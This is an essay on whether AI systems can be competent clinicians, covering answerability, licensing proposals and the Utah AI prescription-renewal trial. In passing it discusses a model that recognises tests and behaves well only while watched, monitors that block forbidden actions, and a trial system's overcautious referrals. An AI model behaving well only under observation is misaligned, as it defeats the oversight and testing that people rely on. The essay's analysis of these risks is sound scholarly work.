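High ratings for warmth don't show which of these possibilities is true. The novice tutors in Cho and colleagues' study earned higher scores for caring by following a list of steps, but the scores didn't measure how they felt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. A patient who rates a chatbot's message as kind may be judging the wording accurately.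 But if she would lower her rating on learning that software wrote it, she was rating something besides the wording, presumably the feeling she thought was behind it.

### Someone to blame

Neither understanding nor feeling automatically makes something answerable. Véliz argues that algorithms can't be accountable because they are not sentient. Locking a robot in a cell, she says, would be "mere staging", since losing freedom is no punishment for something that doesn't value it. People harmed by an algorithm seek redress from those who designed it, chose to use it or should have been supervising it.

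Véliz is also suspicious of language that suggests machines are moral agents. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are not morally responsible for what they do, but he still described them as able to "choose their own targets". Véliz objects that such words apply only to moral agents. She worries that if people get used to blaming the machine, its designers and managers will escape blame and become more careless.

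That is a good reason to keep humans answerable, but it would still be one if a future system understood morality perfectly, so we can't learn much from it about the system's competence. Suppose a hospital used a flawless system and made one doctor answer for all its decisions. Patients would have somebody to complain to, but the system would be no better or worse at its work.

The argument about punishment is also narrower than it looks, because making somebody suffer is only part of holding her to account. The thyroid patient whose clinician made a mistake may mainly want an honest explanation, an apology and a corrected dose. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why it acted and why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that the zombie is responsible. Some theories do give a reason, because they put emotion at the centre of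 responsibility, and Semler accepts that their supporters won't agree. An apology from something incapable of regret does seem incomplete, but the explanation and the corrected dose don't. Who has to pay when an AI system errs is a separate legal matter.

### Acting on norms without feeling

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) makes the fullest case on the other side, arguing that something without any feelings could in principle be a person in the political sense. It relies on John Rawls, who held that people count as free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself.

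A sense of justice is the more relevant of the two, since a judge doesn't need a plan for her own happiness to judge well. For Rawls, it includes the ability to understand fair principles, apply them, and act *from* them rather than merely in accordance with them. Kant's shopkeepers differ in the same way, and a system without an inner life seems bound to fail this last requirement.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls drew the distinction to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and who will defect when the balance of power shifts. On this reading, the problem with these citizens is that their good behaviour is fragile, not that it is insincere. An agent acts from a principle if it would stick to the principle in all circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit the agent. A feeling may produce this steadiness in human beings, and training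 might produce it in a machine.

They treat the sense of justice as one example of a general "normative competence", the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions according to many kinds of moral norm. They make a parallel argument about concern. Valuing other people means giving weight to how their lives go, for their own sake. Humans usually do this through warm feelings, but there may be other ways. They say that anyone who thinks such a capacity counts for less without sentience must explain why. They think leading models already have considerable normative competence, but they don't think today's AI agents have the two moral powers, and they don't expect the powers to appear unless developers deliberately build them in.

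This is a persuasive account of what we want from an honest official. But one mechanism Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest for keeping a system to its principles, a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions, shows a weakness in the account. If a shopkeeper's till won't open unless the change is correct, his customers are safe in every circumstance, but nobody would call him honest. They could reply that the agent is the whole system, monitor included, much as a person's conscience is part of her. That reply works better for a monitor that weighs reasons than for one that matches forbidden phrases. A steady result isn't enough, because it also matters whether the reasons produce it.

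They also point out that researchers can test a machine's commitments in ways they can't test a person's, by putting it in thousands of situations in which fairness does and doesn't serve its interests. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand certainty from machines. They acknowledge, but set aside, the objection that a sophisticated system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is a bigger problem for their account than they allow, because an agent that behaves well only while someone is testing it would pass, even though it is precisely the fair-weather citizen whom Rawls wanted to exclude. Examining the model's internals may eventually help, but as they say, that science is at an early stage.

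### Two clinicians

The two sides can be compared by how they would judge two human clinicians, Ruth and Tom. Ruth reads every record closely. She slows down and explains more when a patient sounds frightened, and she stays late to chase missing results, because she thinks patients are entitled to this care. She feels nothing for them. Tom is moved by everyone he treats and remembers their children's names, but he forgets to order the blood test for about one patient in ten.

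The thyroid patient from the first example is safer with Ruth than with Tom, and a licensing board would be right to keep her and suspend him. Feeling is therefore not sufficient for competence in this role, and it doesn't seem necessary either. Much like Peter, Tom means well but can't rely on himself, so he ought to use a checklist or let a more careful colleague decide. His concern for his patients gives him a good reason to accept that help.

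Ruth fits Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of a moral agent, but she also fits Véliz's. She has been ill and frightened herself, so she knows what she is sparing her patients, and she would mind losing her licence. The two sides would disagree about her only if she had no experiences at all but behaved the same way. Véliz would then say that she is no longer a moral agent, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would see no reason to stop calling her one. Her patients would still get the same prescriptions, equally good explanations and equally prompt phone calls. We know that she behaves the same way at three in the morning with nobody watching only because the example calls her conscientious, and such consistency is the hardest thing to establish about a real system.

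Some patients might still lose something if a non-conscious system cared for them. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) discusses the idea that we have no reason to prefer one of two human doctors if they are equally good at medicine and equally capable of moral decisions. Semler argues that this doesn't extend to a choice between a conscious moral agent and a non-conscious one, because some situations call for more than moral agency, especially those involving relationships and certain kinds of responsibility. Sitting with a dying man is probably such a situation, while renewing a prescription rarely is, and a nurse may do both in the same afternoon. If so, a non-conscious system could be competent for most of the nurse's duties but unable to perform a few of them, however well it behaved.

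It would also be a mistake to hide the gap by making systems sound more moved. Ruth can tell a widow she is sorry without misleading her much, because people understand this as courtesy. A patient who takes the same words from a chatbot as evidence of feeling is more likely to end up with a false belief about who, or what, is looking after him. Developers who train a chatbot to sound that way because patients rate it higher are themselves misleading those patients.

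## The view that competence is shown through supervised practice and licensing

A licensing board judges Ruth by her examination results and her supervisors' observations, and it keeps the power to act if she later does harm. It can't tell whether she feels anything for her patients, and it doesn't try to find out. Some doctors and lawyers think regulators should treat AI systems in much the same way. They think it is more useful to ask how much of a role a system has shown it can be trusted with, and under what supervision, than whether it is competent in some full sense.

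How much a system is allowed to do can differ between parts of a role. It might renew thyroid prescriptions alone and draft letters for a doctor to check, but have no part in telling patients bad news.

### Entrusting one activity at a time

Medical educators already divide roles into separate activities. The Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced the "entrustable professional activity", a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown she can do it. Renewing repeat prescriptions could be one such activity, but good communication could not, because it is a quality people show in many activities rather than a task to hand over.

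For each activity, the supervisor chooses a level of supervision:

1. The trainee only watches.
2. She does the work under direct supervision, with the supervisor present.
3. She does it under indirect supervision, with the supervisor available if she needs help.
4. She does it unsupervised.
5. She supervises others who do it.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that AI systems should move from observation towards independence in the same way. It points out that a tool may be suitable for explaining a concept to a student but not for deciding whether the student should progress.

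Entrustment covers work that the supervisor won't see, so she needs to know more than how often the trainee has been right. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an AI tool by three characteristics: ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). It also proposes an entrustment scale specifically for AI. The paper is about educational work, such as screening applications to medical school, so using the scheme for patient care would extend it beyond what the paper covers.

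Integrity is fairly easy to test in a prescribing system. Testers could remove the blood results from a hundred records and count how often the system reports that it couldn't check them. Benevolence is harder to test, partly because the owner's interests matter as well as the system's behaviour. Doctronic initially charged $4 for each renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. A company paid per renewal has some reason to prefer a system that approves more.

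The supervisor also has to be good at supervising. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PACE*, want clinicians to assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, and want educators to check that trainees have enough clinical judgement to do so. Otherwise a hospital could record that a human approved every decision, even if that person couldn't have recognised a bad one.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) set out a more cautious series of stages in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. A system first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a few well-defined actions under continued supervision. It moves to each new stage only when evidence supports the move, and no stage gives it full independence.

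### How a licence for software would work

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Device regulation fits a program that classifies lung lesions better than it fits a language model that can discuss any illness. It is also unclear who is responsible to the regulator when one company builds the model, a second adapts it and a third adds more software.

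Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, written with Ateev Mehrotra, therefore propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a summary of the scheme. Applied to a system that renews prescriptions, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Entry tests.** The system takes the equivalent of a national board examination for each competence it claims, such as spotting drug interactions.
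2. **Scope of practice.** The licence lists what the system may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It also tells clinicians how to supervise each function.
3. **Supervised period.** The system completes a "residency" in health systems accredited for the purpose. Any hospital that adopts it later makes its own checks and can switch it off.
4. **Renewal.** Each year the system takes updated tests, and the board reviews its results with real patients.
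5. **Discipline.** The board investigates complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it records these actions in a public database.
6. **Liability.** The supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk. As the system gains autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work, liability moves to the developer.

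Ideally, a new federal board would run all this. The FDA could assess systems before they reach the market, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar scheme for AI agents that plan and carry out care without a human directing each step. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist examinations. It would then work under supervision in the clinic that wanted to use it. The licence would cover a defined set of tasks in that setting and last one or two years.

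Bergman and his co-authors set a high standard, since about half of human candidates score below the median and many of them still become doctors. But they rely on examinations written for people, whereas Bressman and his co-authors want tests of the specific functions a system will perform. The second approach seems better for renewing prescriptions, because a system could do very well on questions about surgery and still fail to notice that a blood test is out of date.

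They also differ in what they expect licensing to achieve. Bergman thinks AI that assists doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only systems working with little or no supervision can. If he is right, patients benefit most at the levels of autonomy where humans see least of what the system does, so the evidence collected before a system reaches those levels has to be very good.

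### The bill in Congress and the trial in Utah

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let AI systems qualify as practitioners who can prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues think that removing the sign-off may still be a stretch. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues report in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

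Utah went ahead by suspending some of its own rules under a 2024 state law that lets officials waive particular requirements for a limited trial. Mello (2026) explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that, under its agreement with Doctronic, the state won't enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to the contract. The trial covers 192 drugs. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

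Doctronic's system therefore has a waiver rather than a licence, and it didn't have to pass a public examination to get it. The company told regulators that the system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. However, the company had reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is different work from renewing prescriptions.

The supervised part of the trial is closer to what the licensing proposals recommend. The Utah Department of Commerce describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. These phases are much like ten Cate's levels, except that sampling continues after the system starts to work alone.

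TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

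These figures imply that doctors would have done the same as the system in about 85 of every 100 cases. In another nine, the system was overcautious, which mainly takes extra time. In six or seven, it would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted to know more. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement on renewals rose to 97% after a second review, which would reduce the six or seven to about two. In the third phase, nobody would look at most of these cases before the patient took the medicine.

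The results are less independent than they sound. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The doctors also judged each renewal from information the system had gathered. If the system never asked the thyroid patient about her weight, a doctor reading its summary might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of patients who mention a headache or a rash at a renewal visit. A clinician then has to work out whether the medicine is causing it.

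State officials have a reasonable reply to part of this. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* say that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If doctors disagree about one renewal in ten, nobody should expect the system to match all of them. But equal rates of agreement don't imply equal safety, because two doctors may disagree about borderline cases while a system misses something obvious.

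The state has since asked for third-party validation of the data, tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care, and removed one drug. About three months into the trial, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It also acknowledged that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, having scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

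Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more trials that Utah announced in October 2026. One system draws up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, another renews prescriptions, and the third, from Nolla Health, can write new prescriptions for certain acne medicines. The state is considering four long-term arrangements: physician-style licensing with a "digital residency", permanent collaboration with doctors, a system based on clinical trials, and monitoring over a product's whole life.

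### One mistake in a hundred posts

Licensing a model differs from licensing a person because the same model can hold many posts. Suppose a hundred clinics each employ one clinician, and each clinician has an independent 1% chance of believing, falsely, that two particular drugs are safe together. On average, one of the hundred will be wrong. Now suppose that one model fills all hundred posts and has a 1% chance of holding the same false belief. The expected number of wrong posts is still one, but the possible outcomes are very different:

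| Posts with the false belief | 100 separate clinicians | One model in 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| 1 to 4 | 63% | 0% |
| 5 to 99 | 0.3% | 0% |
| All 100 | practically 0% | 1% |

The model is usually better, since there is a 99% chance that no clinic has the problem. But when it is wrong, a patient who goes to another clinic for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer. Asking another copy of the model to check the first won't help either.

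A supervised period may not catch such a mistake. Becker's reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. If the dangerous pair of drugs turns up in one request out of 5,000, the chance that it will appear in 250 renewals is only about 5%. It would come up about once a year for a doctor who handles 5,000 requests a year, and 200 times for a system that handles a million. Testers can write cases with rare combinations, but only for the dangers they think of.

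Clinicians also share mistakes, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. For decades, most doctors wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid when a bacterium caused many of them. A shared mistake in software is easier to correct than one shared by clinicians, because one update can reach every clinic, but someone has to notice the mistake first. If each clinic sees only two odd cases a year, none may suspect the system until someone puts the reports together, which is a good argument for a central board that collects them.

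Using several models would also help. If five unrelated models filled twenty posts each, the chance that all five had the false belief would be one in ten billion. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the true chance is surely higher. A regulator could estimate how much higher by giving every model the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together.

### When the licensed system changes

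Updates correct mistakes but can also introduce new ones. If the old version of a system gets 960 out of 1,000 test cases right and the new version gets 970, the new version is better overall, but 25 of its 30 errors might be in cases that the old one handled correctly. Doctors who had learned where the old version made mistakes could miss these new errors.

People change too, but a doctor's views about 60 of her patients don't usually change overnight. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after customers have adopted it, with less scrutiny than the original got. Bressman and colleagues propose annual tests, but these could leave a changed system in use for months before anyone tested it again. A stricter rule would require every update to pass the tests before it replaced the old version.

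The system has to be updated when medical guidance changes or manufacturers withdraw drugs, so freezing it permanently isn't a solution. Even a change the board orders as discipline produces a new version, which may need its own supervision.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

A rule that makes the supervising clinician liable is fair only if she can really supervise. A doctor who has to approve sixty renewals an hour has one minute for each, so she can do little to prevent a bad one, even though she would be liable for it.

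LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, most of them from a single university hospital system, about AI prescribing. Only 23.5% supported letting AI refill even low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients without a clinician's approval. About two thirds said they wouldn't permit AI prescribing unless the system's confidence was "calibrated" and it passed cases to a clinician when that confidence was low. If a system is calibrated, about 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are correct.

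The researchers also described patients who had serious reactions to a drug that an AI system prescribed. In every version, the prescribers held organisations more responsible than individuals. They held the clinician more responsible for agreeing with the system when it had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence. That seems right, because a warning gives her a reason to look harder and a real chance to stop the mistake.

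LaRocco and colleagues conclude that such safeguards take away much of what people mean by "autonomy". That conclusion goes a little too far. In the Utah figures, the system passed 28% of cases to a doctor. The other 72% wouldn't need one if the system's judgement about them were good enough, but that is difficult to establish.

Insurance helps compensate patients, but it is more complicated when clinics use the same model, because they can all be affected by the same mistake. An insurer who covers a hundred doctors can expect fairly steady claims, while one who covers a single model in a hundred clinics may have years without any and then a hundred at once. The developer could be bankrupt by the time the last patient sues, so a licensing board would need to require enough insurance or capital to cover such a year. Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable if its system's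 errors injure patients, and Utah has since had the terms changed to clarify liability.

### Whether software can be disciplined

Licensing seems to presuppose that the licence holder can be disciplined. A doctor who loses her licence loses income and standing, which warns other doctors. A model loses nothing if its licence is withdrawn, so if answerability is a moral requirement for competence, a licensing board's discipline of software is an empty formality.

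Supporters of licensing can reply that boards discipline doctors mainly to protect patients, and that suspending a system protects them at least as well. Suspension can also deter the company, which loses revenue and has the suspension listed in a public database. Aviation regulators similarly approve aircraft designs and can ground every aircraft of a type for safety reasons. The reply is convincing on safety, but it suggests that the software's licence is closer to an aircraft's certificate than to a doctor's licence, and that the duties that normally come with a licence belong to the company.

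Revoking the licence may also be hard. If one system handled 40% of a state's renewals, switching it off would leave many patients without their medicine the next day, so a board might choose probation when it should suspend the system. The board could avoid this by requiring clinics to keep enough staff, or a second system, to take over, though this would reduce the savings.

### Whether regulators know enough

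Members of state medical boards know medicine, but few can judge how a model was trained or what an update has changed. Utah's technology officials lacked medical expertise. They consulted several medical professionals before the trial began, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state has since set up an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. It has also asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new trials, which is a lot of work for an advisory board whose members also see patients.

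Medical boards, however, rely on national organisations to write the examinations for doctors, and could do the same for AI. Bergman would have states leave certifying competence to a federal office and concentrate on scope, supervision and enforcement. Developers' fees would pay for the office, as companies' fees help to pay for the FDA. The fees would pay for expertise, but they would also make the office financially dependent on the companies it examines. Many of the people qualified to work there would also have worked for those companies or hope to. Bressman accepts that states may want to experiment before Congress acts, but insists that they set clear standards themselves instead of letting developers set the terms.

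Outside evaluators are a cheaper way to start, and Utah is adding them to its new trials (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). They will be most useful if they can see the original patient conversations as well as the system's summaries, and can call some of those patients to ask what the system missed.

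## Whether a competence includes the history that produced it

Outside evaluators look at what a system does now. A licensing board also asks a doctor where she trained and who supervised her, and critics of AI often point out that software has no such past. They might mean any of three things:

- History is part of what a competence is. Something with the wrong past wouldn't be competent, however well it worked.
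- History is the only way to get the competence. Something that had the ability without the past would be competent, but in practice nothing ever will.
- History is good evidence of the competence. A long apprenticeship gives us reason to expect good work from someone we haven't yet seen working.

Some properties depend on a thing's history. A perfect copy of a twenty-pound note is a forgery because the Bank of England didn't issue it. Strength doesn't depend on history in this way. A perfect copy of a strong arm would be strong, even though exercise is almost the only way to get a strong arm and years of rowing are good evidence that somebody has one.

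People who think competence is reliable success need only the claim that a person's history is evidence of competence. The same is true of supporters of licensing, who want a supervised period because of what it reveals. Stuart Dreyfus and Harry Collins need the claim that there is only one way to acquire the competence. Dreyfus thinks nobody becomes an expert without caring how her own choices turn out, and Collins thinks nobody acquires a group's tacit knowledge without taking part in its life. Neither has to claim that an expert's past is part of her expertise. The six abilities that Hills says make up moral understanding are all things a person can do now. Answerability is the only requirement that may itself include history.

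Anyone who objects that an AI system never went to medical school usually also needs to argue either that only medical school could produce the ability or that we have no other good evidence that the system has it.

### A surgeon from the swamp

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical copy. The copy, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write his philosophy papers. If the same thing happened to Clare, a surgeon who has removed 3,000 gallbladders, her duplicate would go to the hospital and remove another exactly as Clare would have, despite never having held a scalpel.

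Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never known anything, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. If he was right, Clare's duplicate greets the theatre nurse without recognising him, and doesn't mean a clamp when she asks for one. The claim about the nurse is plausible, since nobody can recognise an old colleague she has never met, but the claim about the clamp is harder to believe. Even if both are true, it doesn't follow that she is incompetent unless surgery requires thoughts in Davidson's sense, and the patient gets the same operation whether or not she has them.

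The philosopher Ruth Millikan reached a similar verdict, but she was concerned about Swampman's missing ancestors, whereas Davidson was concerned about his missing personal past (Millikan 1996, *On Swampkinds*). In her view, a heart that stops has failed because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Nothing in Swampman has such a history, so nothing in him works properly or improperly, except relative to what some observer wants. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. She concludes that he doesn't think. Many philosophers can't accept this. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which Swampman was their main reason for not adopting theories of this kind.

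The duplicate can still be competent under Millikan's argument. Calling her competent implies a standard that she could fail to meet, but in surgery that standard comes from outside the surgeon. Cutting the wrong duct is bad surgery because of what it does to the patient, whether or not the surgeon had ancestors. Millikan makes an exception for an observer's interests, and a hospital needs only that exception to judge the duplicate's competence.

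Millikan's use of the word "ability" also suggests that she is asking a different question. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, explain that for Millikan an ability to recognise something depends on which past successes account for the mechanism in a person's head. Someone can therefore have the ability with no present capacity to recognise the thing. On this usage, a surgeon who could no longer tell a duct from an artery after a stroke might still have the ability, while the duplicate, who never confuses them, would lack it. This usage may help to settle what a confused thought is about, but it would be a bad basis for choosing surgeons.

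Other philosophers tie ability to what someone would do now, and they reach the opposite verdict. Sosa treats a competence as a disposition to succeed, which the duplicate has as soon as she exists. In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) treats a general ability as an intrinsic property, one that depends only on what the agent is like in herself, which leads her to succeed in most normal situations when she tries. An exact duplicate shares every intrinsic property, so she has the same general abilities. Pavese also favours accounts of expertise based on how well experts perform over those based on how long they have practised.

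Millikan raises a good question for those who leave history out of competence, which is what makes a situation normal. Swampman might mistake his wife's sister for his wife across a garden, and he would do worse at a magicians' convention or in a laboratory full of illusions. Millikan argues that only history can settle which of these possible failures count, because each of us trained our senses and concepts in particular surroundings. She may be right about thought in general, but for a role, the conditions are part of the job. A surgeon has to cope with scarred tissue and unusual anatomy but not with illusions, and a hospital can specify this without asking how she learned.

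We can test more directly whether history is part of competence. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts that Swampman can't serve as a clear example of a thinking creature, but still uses him to test what contributes to an explanation. The test is to remove something and see whether the explanation still works. For example, a student who thinks that quantum physics depends on conscious observers can imagine a laboratory in a universe without any. The explanations work just as well there, so they don't depend on consciousness.

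Clare's operations go well because she knows the anatomy, has steady hands and checks before she cuts. If a duplicate were like her in everything but her past, we could explain its operation equally well. Millikan could object that the duplicate lacks knowledge because it lacks that past, but whatever it has instead plays the same part in the explanation. If competence is what explains good performance, Clare's past explains how she became competent but isn't part of her competence.

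We need real cases of learning to find out whether there is any other practical way to become competent. The swamp example can't show this, because nobody expects a surgeon to form by chance in a swamp. Millikan reports biologists' objection that even a molecule like haemoglobin can't form by chance collisions, because it needs a long series of reactions in the right order.

### Drill, training and talent

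Gilbert Ryle thought that it matters how people learn. Pavese reports that he distinguished drill, or mindless repetition, which produces habits, from training, which produces skills because a teacher's criticism and example draw on the pupil's own judgement and the pupil thinks about what he is doing. Ryle's rock-climber applies what he has learned to a new rock face, and his cricketer has to make a catch he can't have practised exactly, since no earlier ball came at that speed and height. On a ward, drill might teach a nurse to read every patient's wristband aloud, but she needs training to know what to do when the wristband doesn't match the notes.

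Language models may have more than habits, even though their training looks like drill on an enormous scale. Philosophers often assume that learning from rewards is passive, which Pavese calls a myth. She describes an experiment in which people learn to press different buttons for two snacks, and one of the snacks then becomes less attractive. Somebody who now presses less for that snack is acting on what she wants, while somebody who presses as much as before has formed a habit. Both learned from rewards, so knowing that a learner was rewarded doesn't tell us whether she will act on what she wants or out of habit.

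We can test models the same way, by changing the goal and seeing whether their behaviour changes. It often does. A model told that a letter is for a child, not a consultant, will write a different letter. But the models in Collins and Thorne's apocalypse puzzle answered as if everybody still wanted the car. Pavese mentions people who have just moved house and find themselves driving to the old one, which is much the same mistake. Models, like people, seem to have some flexible abilities and some habits. A tester who wants to know which of them produced a good score should change the aim of the task as well as its details.

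Pavese uses "skill" more narrowly than most people do, distinguishing it from instinct and talent. Instincts develop in nearly every healthy member of a species, whatever the surroundings. A female mallard raised only among pintail ducks will court a male mallard the first time she sees one. Talents are also inborn, but they vary between individuals. Skills develop only in the right surroundings and can be improved. Skilled people also have control over what they do, so they can stop, adapt to a new aim or make a mistake on purpose, as a gymnastics teacher does when she shows her pupils a common fault.

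In *The Epistemology of Skills*, Pavese calls skills "actively learned abilities" and also says that they are learnable. The difference hardly matters in ordinary life, but it matters for Clare's duplicate. Her ability to remove gallbladders is learnable, since other people learn it and she can keep improving at it, but she never learned it herself. She can also show a trainee a common mistake. Whether her ability is a skill is partly a question about words, because people have to choose how to use a word when two things that normally go together occur separately. Millikan, who thinks her own dispute about Swampman is more than verbal, takes a good example of a merely verbal dispute from William James. His friends argued over whether a man who circles a tree has gone round the squirrel on its trunk if the squirrel keeps turning to face him.

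A hospital has more reason to ask whether an ability can still improve than how it was acquired. The duplicate has learned nothing so far, but she will learn from her mistakes. A language model in use usually won't, unless someone intervenes. If learnability matters because it lets people correct and extend what they can do, the model's failure to learn is a worse defect than the duplicate's lack of a past.

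The claim that people can't acquire skills without practice has better support. Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, holds that we generally can't learn a skill by being told about it. His example is a cook who has watched an instructor make paella and made it once with the instructor's help. When she cooks alone, she often overcooks the rice or puts in too little stock. But practice need not mean a career, or even be deliberate at first. Pavese argues that a complete beginner can't yet perform the action intentionally, so her first practice can only be doing it by accident. A model that starts with random parameters can practise in this minimal sense, so the need for practice doesn't exclude models and is a reason to give them more of it.

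### A surgeon without an upbringing

Suppose the duplicate nicks an artery on her first day, repairs it, and tells the patient, although nobody else noticed. Clare would have done the same because her parents and teachers raised her to. The duplicate can explain as well as Clare could why patients should hear about such mistakes, and she would apply that reasoning to new cases, so she passes Hills's test for moral understanding. It is less clear whether she deserves credit for telling the patient, or would have deserved blame for keeping quiet.

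The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the past is irrelevant to this. On his account, people are responsible for what they do when they act on desires they endorse. An addict who is glad of his craving is responsible for taking the drug in a way that an addict who hates his craving is not. It makes no difference how either came to feel as he does. If the duplicate wholeheartedly wants to be honest, she deserves as much credit as Clare.

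John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza disagree with this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They think a responsible action must come from a process in the agent that responds to reasons and is her own. She makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that her choices have effects in the world, accepting that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and having suitable evidence for both views. Children normally come to do this as adults react to their behavior.

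The best argument for including history comes from cases of manipulation. Suppose somebody secretly alters Clare's brain one night, and by morning she wholeheartedly despises poor patients and treats them carelessly. By Frankfurt's test, she is to blame. Many people would rather blame whoever altered her. Fischer and Ravizza can explain why, since she never took responsibility for the process that now produces her choices.

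The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the duplicate's case, because somebody replaced Clare's values, whereas nobody did anything to the duplicate. Manipulation could remove responsibility even if responsibility doesn't require a long past. Even on Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, which require some history, the duplicate could presumably take responsibility during her first few weeks, as patients and colleagues reacted to what she did.

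Developers and parents both deliberately choose values to teach, so deliberate choice alone may not amount to manipulation. But a child can later question those values and change, while a model can criticise its instructions during a conversation but normally can't alter the effects of its training. A model may also fail the requirement of evidence. If it writes that it accepts blame only because raters preferred such answers, the words don't rest on any experience of people holding it to account. Frankfurt's view isn't much easier for an AI system to satisfy, because the system would need desires that it endorses, and nobody knows whether any system has them.

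History may well be part of being answerable, but it doesn't seem to be part of judging well. A person's upbringing is also useful evidence of how they will behave. A hospital hardly checks whether a new nurse will lie to patients for no reason, because nearly everyone who grew up among other people has learned not to. The hospital can't assume that a model has learned this.

### The past that models have

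AI systems do have some history. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024), which argues for AI that learns more as children do, distinguishes three ways of acquiring a competence. Innate competences are present from the start, as when a foal walks within hours of birth. Individuals acquire self-developed competences by acting in the world, as when a toddler finds that moving a leg forward stops her from falling. They learn socially developed competences from other people, through teaching, example or writing.

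A nurse has competences of all three kinds, while a language model gets most of its competences from what people have written. Stefik and Price object that it absorbs this material without the context needed to trace a statement to its source or judge whether to trust it. They retell how an early photo-captioning program from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford described a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. Newer systems are much better at describing pictures, but the worry about trusting sources is harder to dismiss, since a clinician usually knows whether advice came from a guideline or from a drug company's representative.

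The main parts of a clinician's formation compare with a model's as follows:

| | A clinician | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Thousands of cases over many years, including some she seeks out because she is weak at them | Far more attempts, mostly at problems that developers chose |
| Feedback | Slow and patchy, but it includes what happened to the patient and why a colleague disagreed | Fast and plentiful, but often only a score or a preference between two answers |
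| Apprenticeship | More freedom as supervisors come to trust her | Tests before release and sometimes a supervised trial, which teaches the model something only if people use the corrections |
| Upbringing | Years of depending on people who care about her and react to what she does | Raters' preferences, sometimes written principles, and a great deal of text about other people's upbringings |

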